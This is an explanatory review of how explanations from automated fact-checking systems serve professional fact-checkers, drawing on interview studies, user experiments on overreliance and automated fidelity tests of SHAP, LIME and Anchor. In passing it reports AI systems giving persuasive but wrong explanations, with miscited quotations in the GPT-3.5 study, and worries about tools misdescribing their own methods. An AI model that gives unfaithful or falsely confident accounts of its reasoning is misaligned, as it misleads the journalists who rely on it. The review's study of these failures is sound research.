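Suppose a politician says that the country has the highest youth unemployment in Europe. Fact-checkers first decide whether to check the claim. They find claims in trending posts, tips from the public and alerts from monitoring tools, and in some organisations an editor then assigns them. Most interviewees didn't much care how the alert tools worked, because a poor suggestion does little harm. One Nigerian journalist had a theory that his tool picks out sentences with figures or superlatives such as "highest" and "lowest". If he is right, a harmful claim with neither might never reach his editor, and explanations of the claims that the tool did flag would not reveal the omission.

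According to the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026*, the British fact-checker Full Fact and its Spanish counterpart Maldita use language models to find claims among millions of sentences, and a newer version prioritises the most damaging narratives. An editor using such a ranking would need to know what harm the model predicts, because a claim can be easy to check but not worth the time. Fact-checkers have no agreed ranking to compare it with. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) cites a study in which the American fact-checkers Snopes and PolitiFact matched on only 6.5% of claims between 2016 and 2022.

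The second stage, finding evidence, was the core of the job for Warren and colleagues' interviewees. They wanted primary sources, which for the unemployment claim would mean the statistical office's data. A Ukrainian journalist avoided citing news articles because "media will provide interpretation". A Polish director described checking whether a dataset covers the right period, whether its method is sound and whether anyone has altered it. A tool that retrieves evidence should therefore show its search terms, the sources it checked, and why it rated each one relevant and reliable. It should also report what it couldn't find, so that the fact-checker knows to call an official or an academic.

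At the third stage, the fact-checker decides on a verdict, usually with colleagues. At one Polish organisation, everyone on the team has to agree before an article is published. Many claims are neither entirely true nor entirely false. For example, a claim that a country has the highest rate in Europe might be true only within the European Union. An explanation of a system's verdict would have to connect each part of the claim with specific evidence and identify the sources of uncertainty.

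The last stage is explaining the verdict to readers. *Can LLMs Automate Fact-Checking Article Writing?* (2025) argues that automated systems should treat this as a separate task, because experts expect more of an article than of a brief justification. The interviewees adapt their explanations to the verdict. For a false claim, they explain how they know it is false and often where the error came from. A misleading claim takes longer to explain because the article has to supply the missing context. When a claim cannot be verified, some publish all the evidence they have and let readers draw their own conclusions.

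### How fact-checkers read confidence scores

Tools that detect manipulated images and video often return a percentage, such as 99.9% confidence that a clip is AI-generated. An Indian fact-checker who was about 50% sure of his own judgement said a high score made him more confident. Others found the numbers hard to use. The Polish director asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" A Polish fact-checker said a 70% score alone would make him more sceptical. He wanted the reason for the doubt, for example that the key report came from a scientist with a history of retractions.

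The standard answer to the director's question is that a tool with well-calibrated scores is right about 74% of the time when it reports 74%. An evaluator can check this on cases with known answers, but a fact-checker looking at one claim can't. Even a calibrated score doesn't indicate what to do next. A system might report 70% because two good sources conflict, or because it found only one dubious source. In the first case the fact-checker should read both sources closely, and in the second they should look for a better one. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a controlled experiment that compares explanations of uncertainty with explanations of the verdict.

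Five of the ten interviewees dealt with doubtful results by running several tools or finding other ways to check the same material. How much a second tool helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose a fact-checker thinks a video is equally likely to be fake or genuine, and a detector flags 90% of fakes and 10% of genuine videos. A flag raises the probability that the video is fake to 90%. If a second detector has the same error rates but makes its errors independently, a second flag raises the probability to 98.8%. If both detectors always fail on the same videos, a second flag leaves the probability at 90%.

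Seven interviewees asked for information about a tool's developers and training data. Several worked in languages other than English or with African accents, where tools had often failed them, and they wanted to know when to expect such failures. The information is also useful because detectors with similar training data may well fail on the same videos.

### Tracing and repeating the steps

All ten interviewees thought it important to give readers the sources, data and tools behind a fact-check, so that readers could repeat it. A Polish fact-checker described articles that direct readers to a website, then to a database, then to page 43. Another Polish organisation avoids paid detection tools because its readers couldn't use them to check the result.

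Fact-checkers wanted the same from automated systems, in terms a journalist would recognise. An American journalist recalled a tool whose makers had linked to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning. She appreciated the openness but couldn't understand the paper. She would rather know that the tool had searched all of someone's tweets from the past year and filtered them by certain keywords.

A system can be repeatable in the sense that it gives the same output when run again on the same claim, or in the sense that a person can redo the check without it. A text classifier normally meets the first standard, though LIME's explanations of it may change between runs. Neither the classifier nor LIME's explanations help with the second standard, which requires a list of sources and steps.

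An explanation that people can repeat may not be faithful to how the system reached its verdict, and the same is true of fact-checkers' own explanations. Some interviewees said that a verdict can begin as an instinct. The Polish director described research as chaotic and the finished article as a logical sequence of steps. The article gives readers an argument they can check but leaves out much of how the author arrived at it.

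The interviewees disagreed about whether a tool's explanation must match how the tool works. Three would accept an explanation that readers could follow even if the tool worked differently inside. The American journalist worried that such a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". Warren and colleagues found the theme of fidelity in three interviews and replicability in nine. The interviewers adapted their questions as they went along, so these counts don't measure how many interviewees thought each theme mattered.

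Separating the claim being checked from later claims resolves part of the disagreement. Suppose a system rejects the unemployment claim and cites the official figures, and the fact-checker confirms that the figures refute it. The verdict is then safe to publish even if the system ignored the figures and answered from memory. But the unfaithful explanation may lead the fact-checker to conclude that the system reads statistics well and to check its next answer less carefully. Fidelity also matters when an explanation reports a search that found no contrary evidence, because if the search never took place, the report gives no reason to think such evidence doesn't exist.

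### What word highlights can supply

The table compares the needs that Warren and colleagues identified with what an importance score for each word can offer. It also includes predicted harm, to cover the newer ranking tools.

| Stage | What the fact-checker needs to know | What word highlights can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a claim | Why the tool flagged it, and what harm it might do | The words that triggered the alert |
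| Finding evidence | Search terms, sources checked, their relevance and reliability, what is missing | The relevant words in a document the tool has already found |
| Deciding a verdict | Which evidence led to the verdict and how, and what is uncertain | The words that moved the classifier's score |
| Explaining it to readers | Steps that readers can repeat, in detail suited to the verdict | A picture that readers can't reproduce without the classifier |

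Highlights fit the first stage best, because an alert tool reacts to the wording of a sentence. The Nigerian journalist's theory, which he worked out by watching the tool, is itself a word-importance explanation. A leave-one-out test could check it by deleting "highest" and seeing whether the alert disappears. But mistakes do little harm at this stage, so better explanations may not help much.

At the verdict stage, highlighting the retrieved evidence is more promising than highlighting words in the claim. A Polish fact-checker wanted a detection tool to give her timestamps and screenshots of the moments in a video that looked manipulated, both to save time and to show them to her readers. The equivalent for text would be marking the table row that contradicts the claim.

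Some claims have little text to highlight. Of the 619 claims that the Brazilian fact-checker Aos Fatos checked in 2025, 16% involved AI-generated content, up from 7% the year before. The Reuters Institute attributes much of the growth to fabricated visuals.

### What 103 journalists thought of one system

*Explainable Automatic Fact-Checking for Journalists Augmentation in the Wild* (Altoe, Pinto and Pinto, 2025) describes a system that shows more of its work by letting the user inspect the output of every step. A language model turns a claim into ten yes-or-no questions, five that assume it is true and five that assume it is false, and gives a reason for asking each one. The system searches the web for each question, summarises up to ten pages and answers "yes", "no" or "unverified". A classifier converts the answers into a verdict, and a language model writes an article and a summary.

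They recruited 103 journalists through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 93% had dedicated fact-checking experience and 77% had more than two years of it. The participants read a description of the process with a worked example and rated it. They then rated the system's output for five claims. Altoe and colleagues converted the answers to a five-point scale:

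| What the journalists rated | Mean rating out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The process as a whole | 3.48 |
| The questions derived from the claim | 3.86 |
| The answers drawn from the evidence | 3.65 |
| How fully the summary covers the claim | 3.60 |
| How well the summary supports the verdict | 3.57 |
| Factual agreement with a professional's summary | 3.39 |
| Credibility compared with a professional's summary | 3.69 |

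The paper also reports that 92% found the process at least adequately explainable and 93% found it at least adequately trustworthy, but those totals include everyone who chose "adequate", the middle of the scale. Counting only the two highest ratings gives 56% for explainability, 62% for trust, 54% for transparency and 38% for how openly the system selects and validates its sources. The low figure for sources matches the written comments, in which journalists asked for clear criteria for choosing sources and assessing their bias. Interviewees in Warren and colleagues' quite different study had put the same weight on sources, which suggests the same gap.

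The study measured participants' opinions and did not ask them to decide whether a claim was true. No comparison group worked without the explanations. The paper doesn't report whether the system's verdicts on the five claims were correct. In another test, on a mixed set of claims from three fact-checking organisations, the final version of the system scored 70%, even though the test excluded two difficult kinds of claim and counted a verdict as correct if it was within one step on a five-step scale. About three in ten verdicts were therefore off by two steps or more.

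Journalists' opinions of a summary are a poor substitute for checking its accuracy. In 60% of the ratings, the journalists judged the system's summary more credible and rigorous than the professional's, but in a third of the ratings they did not find the two factually aligned. When two summaries disagree on the facts, at least one may be wrong, and the ratings don't show which.

The numbers are also less precise than they look. The process percentages all fit a total of 113 people, not 103 (6.2% of 103 would be 6.4 people), so ten extra respondents may have answered those questions. The narrow intervals around the summary ratings appear to have been calculated as if each journalist's five ratings came from five different people. With only five claims, one unusually good or bad summary could also shift an average noticeably.

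Showing every step doesn't guarantee fidelity either. In one of the paper's examples, the claim is that Wisconsin was the last state to start paying federal unemployment benefits related to COVID, and one generated question is whether records show another state starting later. A "yes" would refute the claim. But the classifier receives only six numbers, the counts of "yes", "no" and "unverified" in each of two sets of five questions, so it can't give that answer more weight than any other in its set. An article that presented the later state as decisive would give a good reason for rejecting the claim, but it would misdescribe how the system reached its verdict.

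### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Fact-checkers raised generative AI's lack of transparency as a concern in *The Impact and Opportunities of Generative AI in Fact-Checking* (2024), which drew on interviews with 38 people at 29 organisations. Between May and September 2025, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts interviewed 29 professionals from 28 organisations operating in 41 countries for *Fact-Checkers Navigating Generative AI* (2026). Some only put questions to a chatbot, while others had built their own systems or chatbots for the public.

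A companion paper, *Fact-checking at a crossroads* (Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts, 2026), lists the tasks involved, including transcribing, summarising, gathering evidence and finding earlier fact-checks of the same claim. These mostly belong to the second stage. The interviewees wanted people to keep control of the verdict, and one warned that generative AI can sound persuasive and confident even when inaccurate.

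The problems they reported directly affect explanations. Sources were difficult to trace, which prevents a fact-checker from following the steps. Probabilistic outputs added uncertainty, since a language model may give a different answer, with different reasons, when asked again. A trial that shows every participant the same saved answer hides this variation, so the evaluator should also run the system several times on each claim and report how often the verdict and the cited sources change. Performance also varied across languages. Fact-checking projects are active in 116 countries and 70 languages, according to PolitiFact (2026), so an explanation that works in English may be of little use to many fact-checkers.

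Bozkurt and colleagues interviewed only people who already used generative AI at work, so their findings don't represent fact-checkers who avoid it. Like Warren and colleagues, they collected accounts of needs and problems. Evaluators can learn from these interviews which explanations are worth building, but not whether those explanations would lead to better verdicts. A fact-checker who asks for the reasons behind a confidence score might still accept a wrong verdict after seeing them.

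Arya and colleagues compared the verdicts of their system, RealTiCheck, with those of professional fact-checkers. RealTiCheck uses language models and web search to decide whether the available evidence supports a claim. Over six days, seven fact-checkers checked 174 claims that were less than 24 hours old.

The results depend on how much of the evidence must support a claim before the system accepts it. With a threshold of 75%, precision was 0.88, meaning that the professionals agreed with 88% of the system's "supported" verdicts. With a threshold of 25%, the F1 score for supported claims was 0.83. If five of eight relevant articles support a claim, the system would accept it at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. An explanation of the verdict therefore needs to include the threshold and the number of articles on each side, not just a list of sources.

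In tests on benchmark data, restricting the evidence to mainstream news raised RealTiCheck's F1 score, averaged over the categories, by 5.9%, but it could also make the explanations less usable for fact-checkers. Several of Warren and colleagues' interviewees would regard those articles as secondary sources and go looking for the original data.

Measuring how often a system's verdicts agree with those of professionals helps an evaluator plan a trial of its explanations, because explanations can only prevent mistakes if the system sometimes makes them. Agreement is not evidence that the explanations help anyone. At the 75% threshold, about one in eight of the system's "supported" verdicts would be a mistake for a fact-checker to catch. However, the professionals didn't always agree with one another, and on claims they judged unanimously the F1 score was 0.87. Their verdicts also reflected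 the evidence available that day. Evaluators running a trial with new claims therefore have to decide in advance whether the "correct" answer is the professionals' verdict at the time or the one that later evidence supports.

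## Testing whether explanations improve judgements about claims

A trial can test whether the explanations that fact-checkers described to Warren and colleagues lead to better verdicts. The evaluator asks people to judge claims whose truth the evaluator already knows, and randomly selects who sees an explanation.

### The groups and the measurements

A basic trial has three groups. The first judges the claims without help, the second sees the system's verdict on each claim, and the third sees the verdict with an explanation. The difference between the second and third groups is the effect of the explanation. Without the second group, an evaluator might credit the explanation with an improvement that came from the verdict. The first group shows what people would have decided on their own, which helps to distinguish those who followed the verdict from those who would have agreed with it anyway.

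If the explanation quotes documents, a fourth group should see the documents without a verdict, because new facts can help people even if the argument built around them doesn't.

The system must be wrong on a known share of the claims, and its errors should be real ones, because people spot an error planted on an easy claim more readily than one on a claim that everybody finds hard. Each claim should also appear in every condition, so that a few difficult claims can't make one condition look worse.

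The evaluator then measures accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, and records the time per claim. The evaluator should also ask participants about usefulness, trust and confidence, but their answers measure opinion. Comparing confidence with accuracy can reveal overconfidence, where people become surer without becoming more accurate.

### Equal accuracy, less resistance to error

Suppose a system checks 100 claims and gets 80 right. Participants call each claim true or false, so anyone who rejects a wrong verdict gives the correct answer. Three groups judge the claims:

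| | No help | Bare verdict | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 80 claims the system gets right | 56 | 70 | 76 |
| Correct on the 20 claims the system gets wrong | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| Correct in total | 68 | 80 | 80 |
| Agree with the system | 64 | 80 | 92 |

The explanation made people more likely to accept the system's verdict, whether it was right or wrong, but did not change their total accuracy. They accepted 95% of the right verdicts, up from 88% without the explanation, and rejected 20% of the wrong ones, down from 50%. Without any help, they would have correctly judged 60% of the claims the system got wrong.

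Appropriate reliance therefore takes two numbers to describe. If the system is right on a share $q$ of the claims, and people accept a share $a$ of its right verdicts and reject a share $r$ of its wrong ones, then

$$\text{accuracy} = qa + (1-q)\,r$$

The two groups are equally accurate only because the example sets $q$ at 0.8. If the same people used a system that was right 90% of the time, the explanation would raise their accuracy from 84% to 88%. If the system was right 60% of the time, the explanation would lower their accuracy from 73% to 65%. If evaluators report $a$ and $r$, readers can redo this calculation for their own system. The result is approximate, because people who see more errors may become more cautious.

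$r$ is particularly important for fact-checkers because accepting a wrong verdict can lead them to publish a false fact-check, while rejecting a right one usually means some extra research.

### An experiment with journalists

*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of a dashboard for checking news. The baseline version showed only a news item, its source and date, and a truthfulness rating. The second version added a readability grade and highlighted check-worthy statements and emotional language in two colours. The third instead added a short text explaining why the item was true or false. Each participant used only one version.

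The dashboard did not use a working AI system. The researchers simulated the ratings and placed the highlights by hand. People also wrote the free-text explanations, which drew on the fact-checking site Snopes and could include facts that were not in the news item. The experiment therefore tests explanations of a quality that future systems might reach. The paper defines highlights as the text segments that most influenced the model's prediction, but there was no model, so the highlights' fidelity could not be measured.

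The 2025 paper gives both 406 and 433 as the number of participants. *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection* (Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference. Of 600 people who took part, 167 failed the test questions. The remaining 433 were 406 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and 27 journalists recruited through media outlets. The two papers share these counts and several test statistics, so they appear to describe the same experiment. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, also links the 2025 paper to the work with 27 journalists. The 2025 abstract describes the 406 as including journalists, which seems to be a mistake.

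The 2025 paper reports 133 people in the baseline group, 140 in the highlights group and 133 in the free-text group. Each group had few journalists, with 8, 9 and 10 in the three groups according to the text of the 2024 paper, but 10, 7 and 10 according to one of its tables.

All participants judged the same eight news items from Snopes and PolitiFact, which were about the environment, crime and gender. They rated each item's truthfulness before and after seeing the dashboard's rating. The dashboard rated six items correctly, but rated one true story as fake and one fake story as true.

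#### Accuracy and its spread

Crowdworkers had an accuracy of 0.73 alone and 0.82 with the dashboard, which was better than the dashboard's own 0.75. Journalists had 0.88 alone and 0.89 with the dashboard, a difference of about two answers in 216 judgements, which could easily be due to chance. The journalists got about seven of the eight items right without help, so they had little room to improve.

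These figures pool all three versions, including the baseline, so they show the effect of the dashboard and not of the explanations. Schmitt and colleagues concluded in 2024 that free text helped crowdworkers come close to the journalists' level. Their evidence is that journalists were significantly more accurate than crowdworkers in the highlights group but not in the free-text group. With about ten journalists per group, a real gap could easily fail to reach significance. A more relevant test would compare crowdworkers who had free text with those who had only the rating, but the paper gives no test statistic for that comparison.

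In 2025, Schmitt and colleagues found that the free-text groups had the highest median accuracy among both journalists and crowdworkers, but individual results varied more. They suggest that free text leaves more room for individual interpretation. For the journalists, the greater variation is hard to distinguish from chance. Each person judged eight items, so one different answer changes a score by 12.5 percentage points. The score of someone with a true accuracy of 85% would vary by about that much from one set of eight items to another.

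The two papers also differ in their conclusions about experts. According to the 2024 paper, the version made no difference to the journalists' accuracy, while the 2025 paper reports a higher median with free text. A few changed answers could produce the higher median, so it is weak evidence that free text helped the journalists.

#### Usefulness and overconfidence

Explanations changed participants' opinions more clearly than their accuracy. On a seven-point scale for usefulness, participants gave free text an average of 6.3 and highlights 6.1. Both scores were significantly higher than the baseline's but not significantly different from each other. The journalists also found both kinds of explanation significantly more useful than the rating alone. In the final questionnaire, they reported more trust in the versions with explanations, although their accuracy had barely changed.

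In answers to open questions, 20% of the baseline group asked for more detail about how the system reached its scores, compared with 10% of the highlights group and 8% of the free-text group, so the explanations evidently gave some participants detail they wanted. But about 69% of answers on how people judge an article's reliability mentioned the reputation of its source, which neither kind of explanation was designed to describe.

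The 2025 abstract warns that explanations can lead to overconfidence, but the results include no measure of confidence. The closest evidence is the 2024 analysis of how far people followed the rating when it was wrong. It gives each judgement a preference score based on the participant's first rating $R_0$, their second rating $R_1$ and the system's rating $R_{\text{AI}}$:

$$\text{preference} = \min\Bigl(1,\ \max\Bigl(0,\ \frac{R_1 - R_0}{R_{\text{AI}} - R_0}\Bigr)\Bigr)$$

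Someone who first rates an item 30% true, sees a system rating of 80% and changes their rating to 60% has moved 30 of the 50 points towards the system's rating, so they score 0.6. If their first rating already equals the system's, they score 1 for keeping it and 0 for changing it.

Both crowdworkers and journalists followed the rating less on the two mislabelled items than on the others, and journalists followed it less than crowdworkers. Seeing the dashboard still made both groups less accurate on those two items and more accurate on the rest. The journalists' average stayed at 0.88 to 0.89 because these losses and gains, which also appear in the worked example, offset each other.

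The 2024 paper attributes blind trust to free text in particular, but its analysis of the mislabelled items combines all three versions, so the rating alone could have misled people just as much. It is also unclear what the free text contained for those two items. A summary from a genuine fact-check would have contradicted the wrong rating and revealed the correct one.

Two features of the design probably made people more resistant to wrong ratings than they would be in a newsroom. The researchers chose a clearly true and a clearly fake story for the wrong ratings, to make the errors easier to detect. They also asked for a judgement before showing the rating, which *Show me the evidence* lists among the known techniques for reducing overreliance. A fact-checker who sees the system's verdict first has not yet formed a judgement to defend.

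### Explaining the verdict or the uncertainty

*Show me the evidence* (January 2026) tested explanations with 208 people recruited through Prolific, none of them chosen for expertise. A language model with 14 billion parameters judged eight claims from professional fact-checking sites, using two documents for each. The researchers selected the claims so that the model was right on four and wrong on four, with high certainty on half and low on half.

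One group saw only the verdict and a certainty score. A second saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of what made the model more or less certain, such as a conflict between the documents. Everyone could open the two documents in the same window, but not see the names of their sources.

Participants chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, rather than judging whether the claims were true. The researchers had asked for a true-or-false decision in early test sessions, but people read the documents and largely ignored the system. The researchers then changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim to direct attention back to the AI. The early result may be as relevant to fact-checkers as the final one, because people who had the evidence and enough time did not need the explanation.

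| | Verdict only | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the prediction when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the prediction when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Appropriate decisions | 68.7% | 68.3% | 69.6% |
| Opened all the documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Usefulness of the explanation, out of 7 | 4.70 | 5.12 | 4.98 |

The third row combines the first two, counting a decision as appropriate if the person used a correct prediction or declined an incorrect one. The groups scored almost the same, and the differences in reliance were not significant. People still rated the verdict explanation significantly more useful than the control text, which only restated the verdict and certainty score. As with the Berlin journalists, higher ratings did not come with better decisions.

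Fewer participants opened all the documents when they had an explanation to read. This could save time, but fact-checkers who have to cite the documents still need to open them.

The paper suggests that explanations tied closely to accessible evidence may avoid the overreliance found in earlier studies. The experiment supports this only weakly, because it had no comparison group without the documents to show that they made the difference. With about 70 people per group, each shown four wrong predictions, it could also have missed a difference of several percentage points. Declining a prediction is easier than correcting it, and someone who opts for more research avoids an error for now but may still reach the wrong verdict later.

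The certainty scores may have confused participants. The system called one claim false with 31% certainty, which a reader could take to mean the claim was probably true. The score came from entropy, which measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the two answers. If the score was one minus the entropy in bits, 31% would correspond to a probability of about 82% for "false". Participants used 63% of the high-certainty predictions and 47% of the low-certainty ones, so how a system expresses certainty can matter more than the type of explanation.

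People who trusted the system more also followed it more (correlation 0.43) and reported using the documents less (−0.29). Within each of the three groups, however, the paper gives a negative correlation between trust and following the system (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35), which is hard to reconcile with the overall correlation of 0.43. The three average −0.29, so they probably describe the use of documents instead.

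### Nine forms of help for people who verify facts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of different kinds of help. People recruited through Prolific judged whether sentences written by the language model Gemini were factually accurate. The researchers also built an AI checker that searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim in the sentence and gave a judgement. On 1,918 sentences, the checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%.

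The checker's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time. People did better on these sentences, so a sensible workflow would have people judge them. The AI's reasoning is also most likely to be wrong on these sentences.

Jain and colleagues gave nine groups different parts of the checker's output and a tenth group no help. No one belonged to more than one group, and each group had about 72 people. The table shows how some of the groups' accuracy on the 280 sentences compared with that of unaided people:

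| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | Better | No clear change |
| Judgement only | Better | No clear change |
| Judgement and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and judgements | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, judgements and confidence | Better | Worse |
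| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

When the AI was right, people shown evidence with reasoning and judgements were the most accurate, at 86%, compared with 71.3% for people without help. But this version was also among those that reduced accuracy most when the AI was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out. Only search results with selected evidence clearly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. With this help, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right and from 61.5% to 64.0% when it was wrong.

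The unaided figures are slightly inconsistent. The AI was right on 60.5% of the sentences, so the weighted average of 71.3% and 61.5% should be about 67%, not 69.3%. Uneven numbers of ratings per sentence might explain some of the gap.

Jain and colleagues describe evidence as the only form of help that helped people when the AI was right without hurting them when it was wrong. By their significance tests, the bare judgement also met that standard. When the AI was wrong, people did slightly worse with the bare judgement than with no help, though not significantly so, and slightly better with evidence. The study gives firmer support for a warning about explanations, because a judgement accompanied by reasoning and evidence made people significantly worse on the sentences the AI got wrong.

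Part of the benefit came from dividing the work between the AI and people. The AI's judgement was used for sentences on which it was confident, and a majority vote of people decided the rest. Accuracy on the whole set was 91.3% when these people had search results and evidence, and 89.3% when they were unaided.

In a later wave with more practised people from the same pool, unaided accuracy on the full set was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Evidence no longer helped on the low-confidence sentences, and the full output with judgements and confidence made people perform significantly worse overall. Practice could explain these differences, but the waves took place at different times, and the people who kept coming back may have been the better ones.

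### Earlier experiments with crowdworkers

Experiments from 2023 used older systems, but they show how a study's design can hide or reveal overreliance. In *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?*, Lim and Perrault (2023) gave 180 people, in six groups of 30, twelve political headlines, half of them true. A control group saw only a "true" or "false" label. The other five groups also saw an explanation in the style of LIME, SHAP, an attention heatmap, social media comments or excerpts from news articles. The comments and articles were real, but the explanations were mock-ups, not the output of a classifier.

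Participants rated each headline from false to true, and Lim and Perrault converted the ratings to a score from 1 to 4. The average score was 3.49 with SHAP, significantly higher than the control group's 3.24, and 3.21 with the attention heatmap. The mock-ups of LIME, SHAP and attention used the same word scores, so differences between their results must come from the display or from chance. The SHAP and LIME displays showed whether a word counted towards "true" or "false", while the attention heatmap showed only how strongly it counted.

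The study calls this score agreement with the fact-checker but calculates it by comparing people's ratings with the truth. This measures agreement only if the label was always right, as it apparently was. In such a trial, an explanation that made people accept every label would get a perfect score.

People's judgements varied significantly less with LIME and SHAP than with the label alone. Lim and Perrault regard this as a benefit because people became more certain of their judgements. But judgements also become more alike when people all follow the same advice, so if some of the labels had been wrong, smaller variation could have meant that more people were making the same mistakes. None of the explanations changed people's willingness to share the headlines.

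Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, did include wrong advice. They gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each, taken from a game in which players write claims to fool one another. GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, read ten passages from Wikipedia and explained whether each claim was true. It was right on 78% of them. The accuracy of the five groups was as follows:

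| What people saw | When GPT-3.5 was right | When GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| GPT-3.5's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

With explanations, people were 74% accurate overall and took 1.0 minutes per claim, compared with 73% and 2.5 minutes with passages. But when the model was wrong, people did worse with its explanation than with no help. Some participants wrote that the explanation was convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even though the quotations or the reasoning were wrong.

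Showing people arguments for both sides removed the harm but also much of the benefit. People had to decide which argument was better, and the model could generate a convincing argument for a falsehood by inventing a detail. When people saw the passages together with the explanation, they took 2.7 minutes per claim and were not significantly more accurate than with the passages alone.

Si and colleagues had no group that saw only the verdict, so their experiment can't separate the effect of a wrong verdict from the effect of the reasoning given with it. They did measure confidence, which the Berlin experiment did not. People who judged wrongly with help from passages or explanations still had an average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1.

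With the rates in the table, the accuracy formula suggests that explanations would beat passages once the model is right on more than about 70% of claims. If the model were right on 95%, accuracy would be 84% with explanations and 78% with passages. The remaining errors could be harder to catch, however, because newer models may contradict themselves less often. Self-contradiction was the most common reason among people who correctly rejected a wrong explanation, as when GPT-3.5 called a claim false and then gave facts that supported it.

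*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (Gong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which crowdworkers saw explanations based on an item's wording, its social context (such as who had shared it), or both. When the two explanations agreed, people detected misinformation more accurately than with either alone. When they conflicted, people did no better than with no explanation. Some took the conflict as a reason to look more closely, while others used it to confirm what they already believed. Agreement is persuasive, but two explanations from the same system may share an error, so a trial should include cases where both support the wrong verdict.

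### Which findings should carry over to professionals

The 27 journalists found explanations more useful but did not become measurably more accurate, and the same was true of the non-experts in *Show me the evidence*. This gap between opinion and performance is the safest finding to apply to professionals, because it appeared among the journalists. A newsroom that chooses a tool by asking staff which explanations they like may therefore learn little about which ones prevent mistakes.

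Wrong advice would probably mislead fact-checkers in a newsroom to some extent too. The journalists followed wrong ratings less than the crowdworkers did, but these ratings still lowered their accuracy. They might resist real errors less well, because real errors tend to fall on difficult claims and come with explanations that fit them. However, fact-checkers in a newsroom can search the web, call an expert and ask a colleague to review the verdict, and these experiments left out those safeguards.

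The large gains in accuracy probably won't carry over to professionals, because the journalists started at 88%, compared with 59% for Si and colleagues' participants and 73% for the Berlin crowdworkers. Jain and colleagues' later wave supports this, since evidence stopped helping once people were better at the task. Professionals may still benefit on claims outside their expertise or in languages they don't read well, where they are closer to beginners.

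The time savings are also doubtful because crowdworkers could stop once they had read an explanation, while a fact-checker who intends to publish must open the sources anyway. An explanation that points to the right paragraph could shorten that work, but one that contains only reasons for a verdict adds to the reading.

The preference for evidence over argument seems likely to hold among professionals, since they already insist on primary sources. But *Show me the evidence* withheld the names of the sources, and some participants took the presence of statistics as a sign of reliability. Professionals would want to know who produced the numbers. A trial with professionals should therefore show sources as a real tool would, even though familiar names will influence their judgement.

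None of these experiments followed people through months of work with the same tool. With long use, fact-checkers could learn where a system fails, but they could also become less attentive if it is right so often that checking it seems pointless. A half-hour trial can't show which effect is stronger.

Recruiting enough professionals is difficult, but the study design can partly make up for this. In the Berlin experiment, each group of about nine journalists made some 18 judgements on wrong advice. With so few judgements, even a fall in resistance from 50% to 20% would be only about two standard errors, barely distinguishable from chance. Suppose instead that 30 fact-checkers each judge 36 claims: 12 without help, 12 with a verdict, and 12 with a verdict and explanation. If the system is wrong on a quarter of each set, every condition has 90 judgements on wrong advice, and the same fall would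 be more than four standard errors.

These figures are optimistic because they treat every judgement as independent. The 90 judgements would concern only nine different claims, and the analysis has to allow for some of those being unusually deceptive. The order of the conditions should also vary from person to person, because someone who notices a bad explanation early may distrust every verdict that follows.

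## Whether fidelity and stability scores predict usefulness

Trials with people are slow and expensive, while fidelity and stability tests need only a computer. Evaluators would save a lot of work if good scores on these tests meant that an explanation would also help its users. Checking this requires measuring fidelity, stability and usefulness on the same explanations. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) did so for three explanation methods and three detectors, which are classifiers that label a text as written by a person or by a language model.

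The detectors are old. Two build on RoBERTa, and the third, DetectGPT, used a language model with only 70 million parameters. They correctly labelled 99%, 92% and 74% of the 305 test documents. These documents were answers to questions on finance, medicine and computing, written by people or by ChatGPT. Besides SHAP and LIME, the study tested Anchor, which gives a rule instead of importance scores. For example, a rule might be that the detector usually labels a document "machine" if it contains the word "delve".

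### Five automated tests

The first two tests measure fidelity and the other three measure stability:

- The pointing game mixes sentences from human and machine documents into one text. If the detector answers "machine", the top-ranked word should come from a machine-written sentence.
- The removal test masks the ten top-ranked words and records how far the detector's accuracy falls.
- The consistency test explains the same document five times and measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.
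- The continuity test has a language model replace one token in a way that keeps the verdict, then measures agreement on the unchanged words.
- The contrastivity test has a language model rewrite the end of a document until the verdict flips. The explanation should then give the new ending higher scores than the old ending, and higher scores than the beginning that both versions share.

| Test (higher is better) | SHAP | LIME | Anchor | Random scores |
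|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | 0.692 | 0.546 | 0.589 | 0.565 |
| Fall in accuracy, percentage points | 50.4 | 46.9 | 28.3 | 51.2 |
| Consistency | 0.695 | 0.136 | 0.160 | −0.167 |
| Continuity | 0.596 | 0.394 | 0.210 | −0.139 |
| New ending above old ending | 0.799 | 0.598 | 0.512 | 0.486 |
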